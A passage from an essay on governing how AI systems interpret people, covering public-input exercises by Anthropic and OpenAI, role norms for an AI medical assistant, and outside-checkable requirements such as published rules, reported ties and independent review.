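Both companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution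 it used for its products. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared the results with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

These exercises had real but small effects. In each, the company chose the participants, framed the task and decided what to do with the results. The exercises concerned how a model should behave in general. Neither company asked people whether an AI should treat a refusal like Ana's as a mistake, or what it should do when two accounts of a person fit equally well. Citizens could discuss those questions without technical knowledge.

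### Role norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues would avoid much of this by giving up preferences as the target. They propose that the people affected by an AI should negotiate norms for its role, like the norms we have for doctors or accountants, and that developers should align the AI with those norms. An AI medical assistant might have to explain each test honestly, answer questions and get consent before booking anything. It could follow these norms whichever interpretation of Ana is right.

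This is attractive because people can write norms down, argue about them and check whether an AI keeps to them.

The usual reply is that norms conflict too. A medical assistant should respect a patient's refusal but also correct misunderstandings that could harm her. If Ana repeats the doctor's figure of 0.2 and still declines, the assistant should drop the subject on the Unconcerned reading but explain more on the Doubter reading. Applying the norm that a refusal should be informed therefore again requires deciding how to interpret her. The 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues used were much less specific than professional norms, so the frequent conflicts among them may overstate how often professional norms conflict. But more specific norms would leave more situations uncovered.

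Tan and colleagues can answer that the negotiators could settle this case too, for example by requiring the assistant to explain the figure twice and then accept whatever Ana decides. The details of such a rule are arbitrary, as they are in many professional rules, but patients would know the rule in advance and could campaign to change it. Norms work less well for a personal assistant that manages someone's whole life, because that role consists largely of doing what the person wants. Role norms greatly reduce, but don't eliminate, the decisions that depend on interpreting Ana.

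### Requirements that outsiders can check

Buyl and colleagues take four conditions for legitimate discretion from the courts: clear frameworks for applying principles, transparency, human review, and a way to update decisions in response to feedback. For an AI that interprets people, we can turn these into requirements that someone outside the company that develops it could test.

1. The developer publishes what it counts as evidence, its constraints, its weights and scale, and its rule for breaking ties. To check this, an outside engineer applies the published rules to the record of a patient like Ana, who has agreed to share it, and sees whether she gets the same readings and the same booking.
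2. The AI reports ties. It tells Ana that she may distrust the scan or may not care much about the benefit, and that it can't tell which. Testers can give it invented patients whose readings tie and others with a clear preference, and count how often it confuses them.
3. Ana can contest a decision without proving that it was mistaken. She could offer a reading that fits her better, show that the AI treated a similar patient differently, or object that whoever chose the rule profits from it. The reviewer must be independent of the developer and able to cancel the booking before the scan takes place.
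4. The developer can revise its rules, and Ana can withdraw any reading she has chosen. After each revision, the developer applies the new rules to past cases and publishes how many decisions would change. This would also help to expose a reading that had become fixed through the AI's own earlier choices.

Publishing the rules isn't enough. A hospital could announce that it always uses the Doubter reading and apply it consistently, while earning a fee from every scan. An auditor could compare its scan bookings with those of hospitals that earn nothing from scans, for patients with similar records. If it books many more, it should have to justify the difference to someone who doesn't share in the money.
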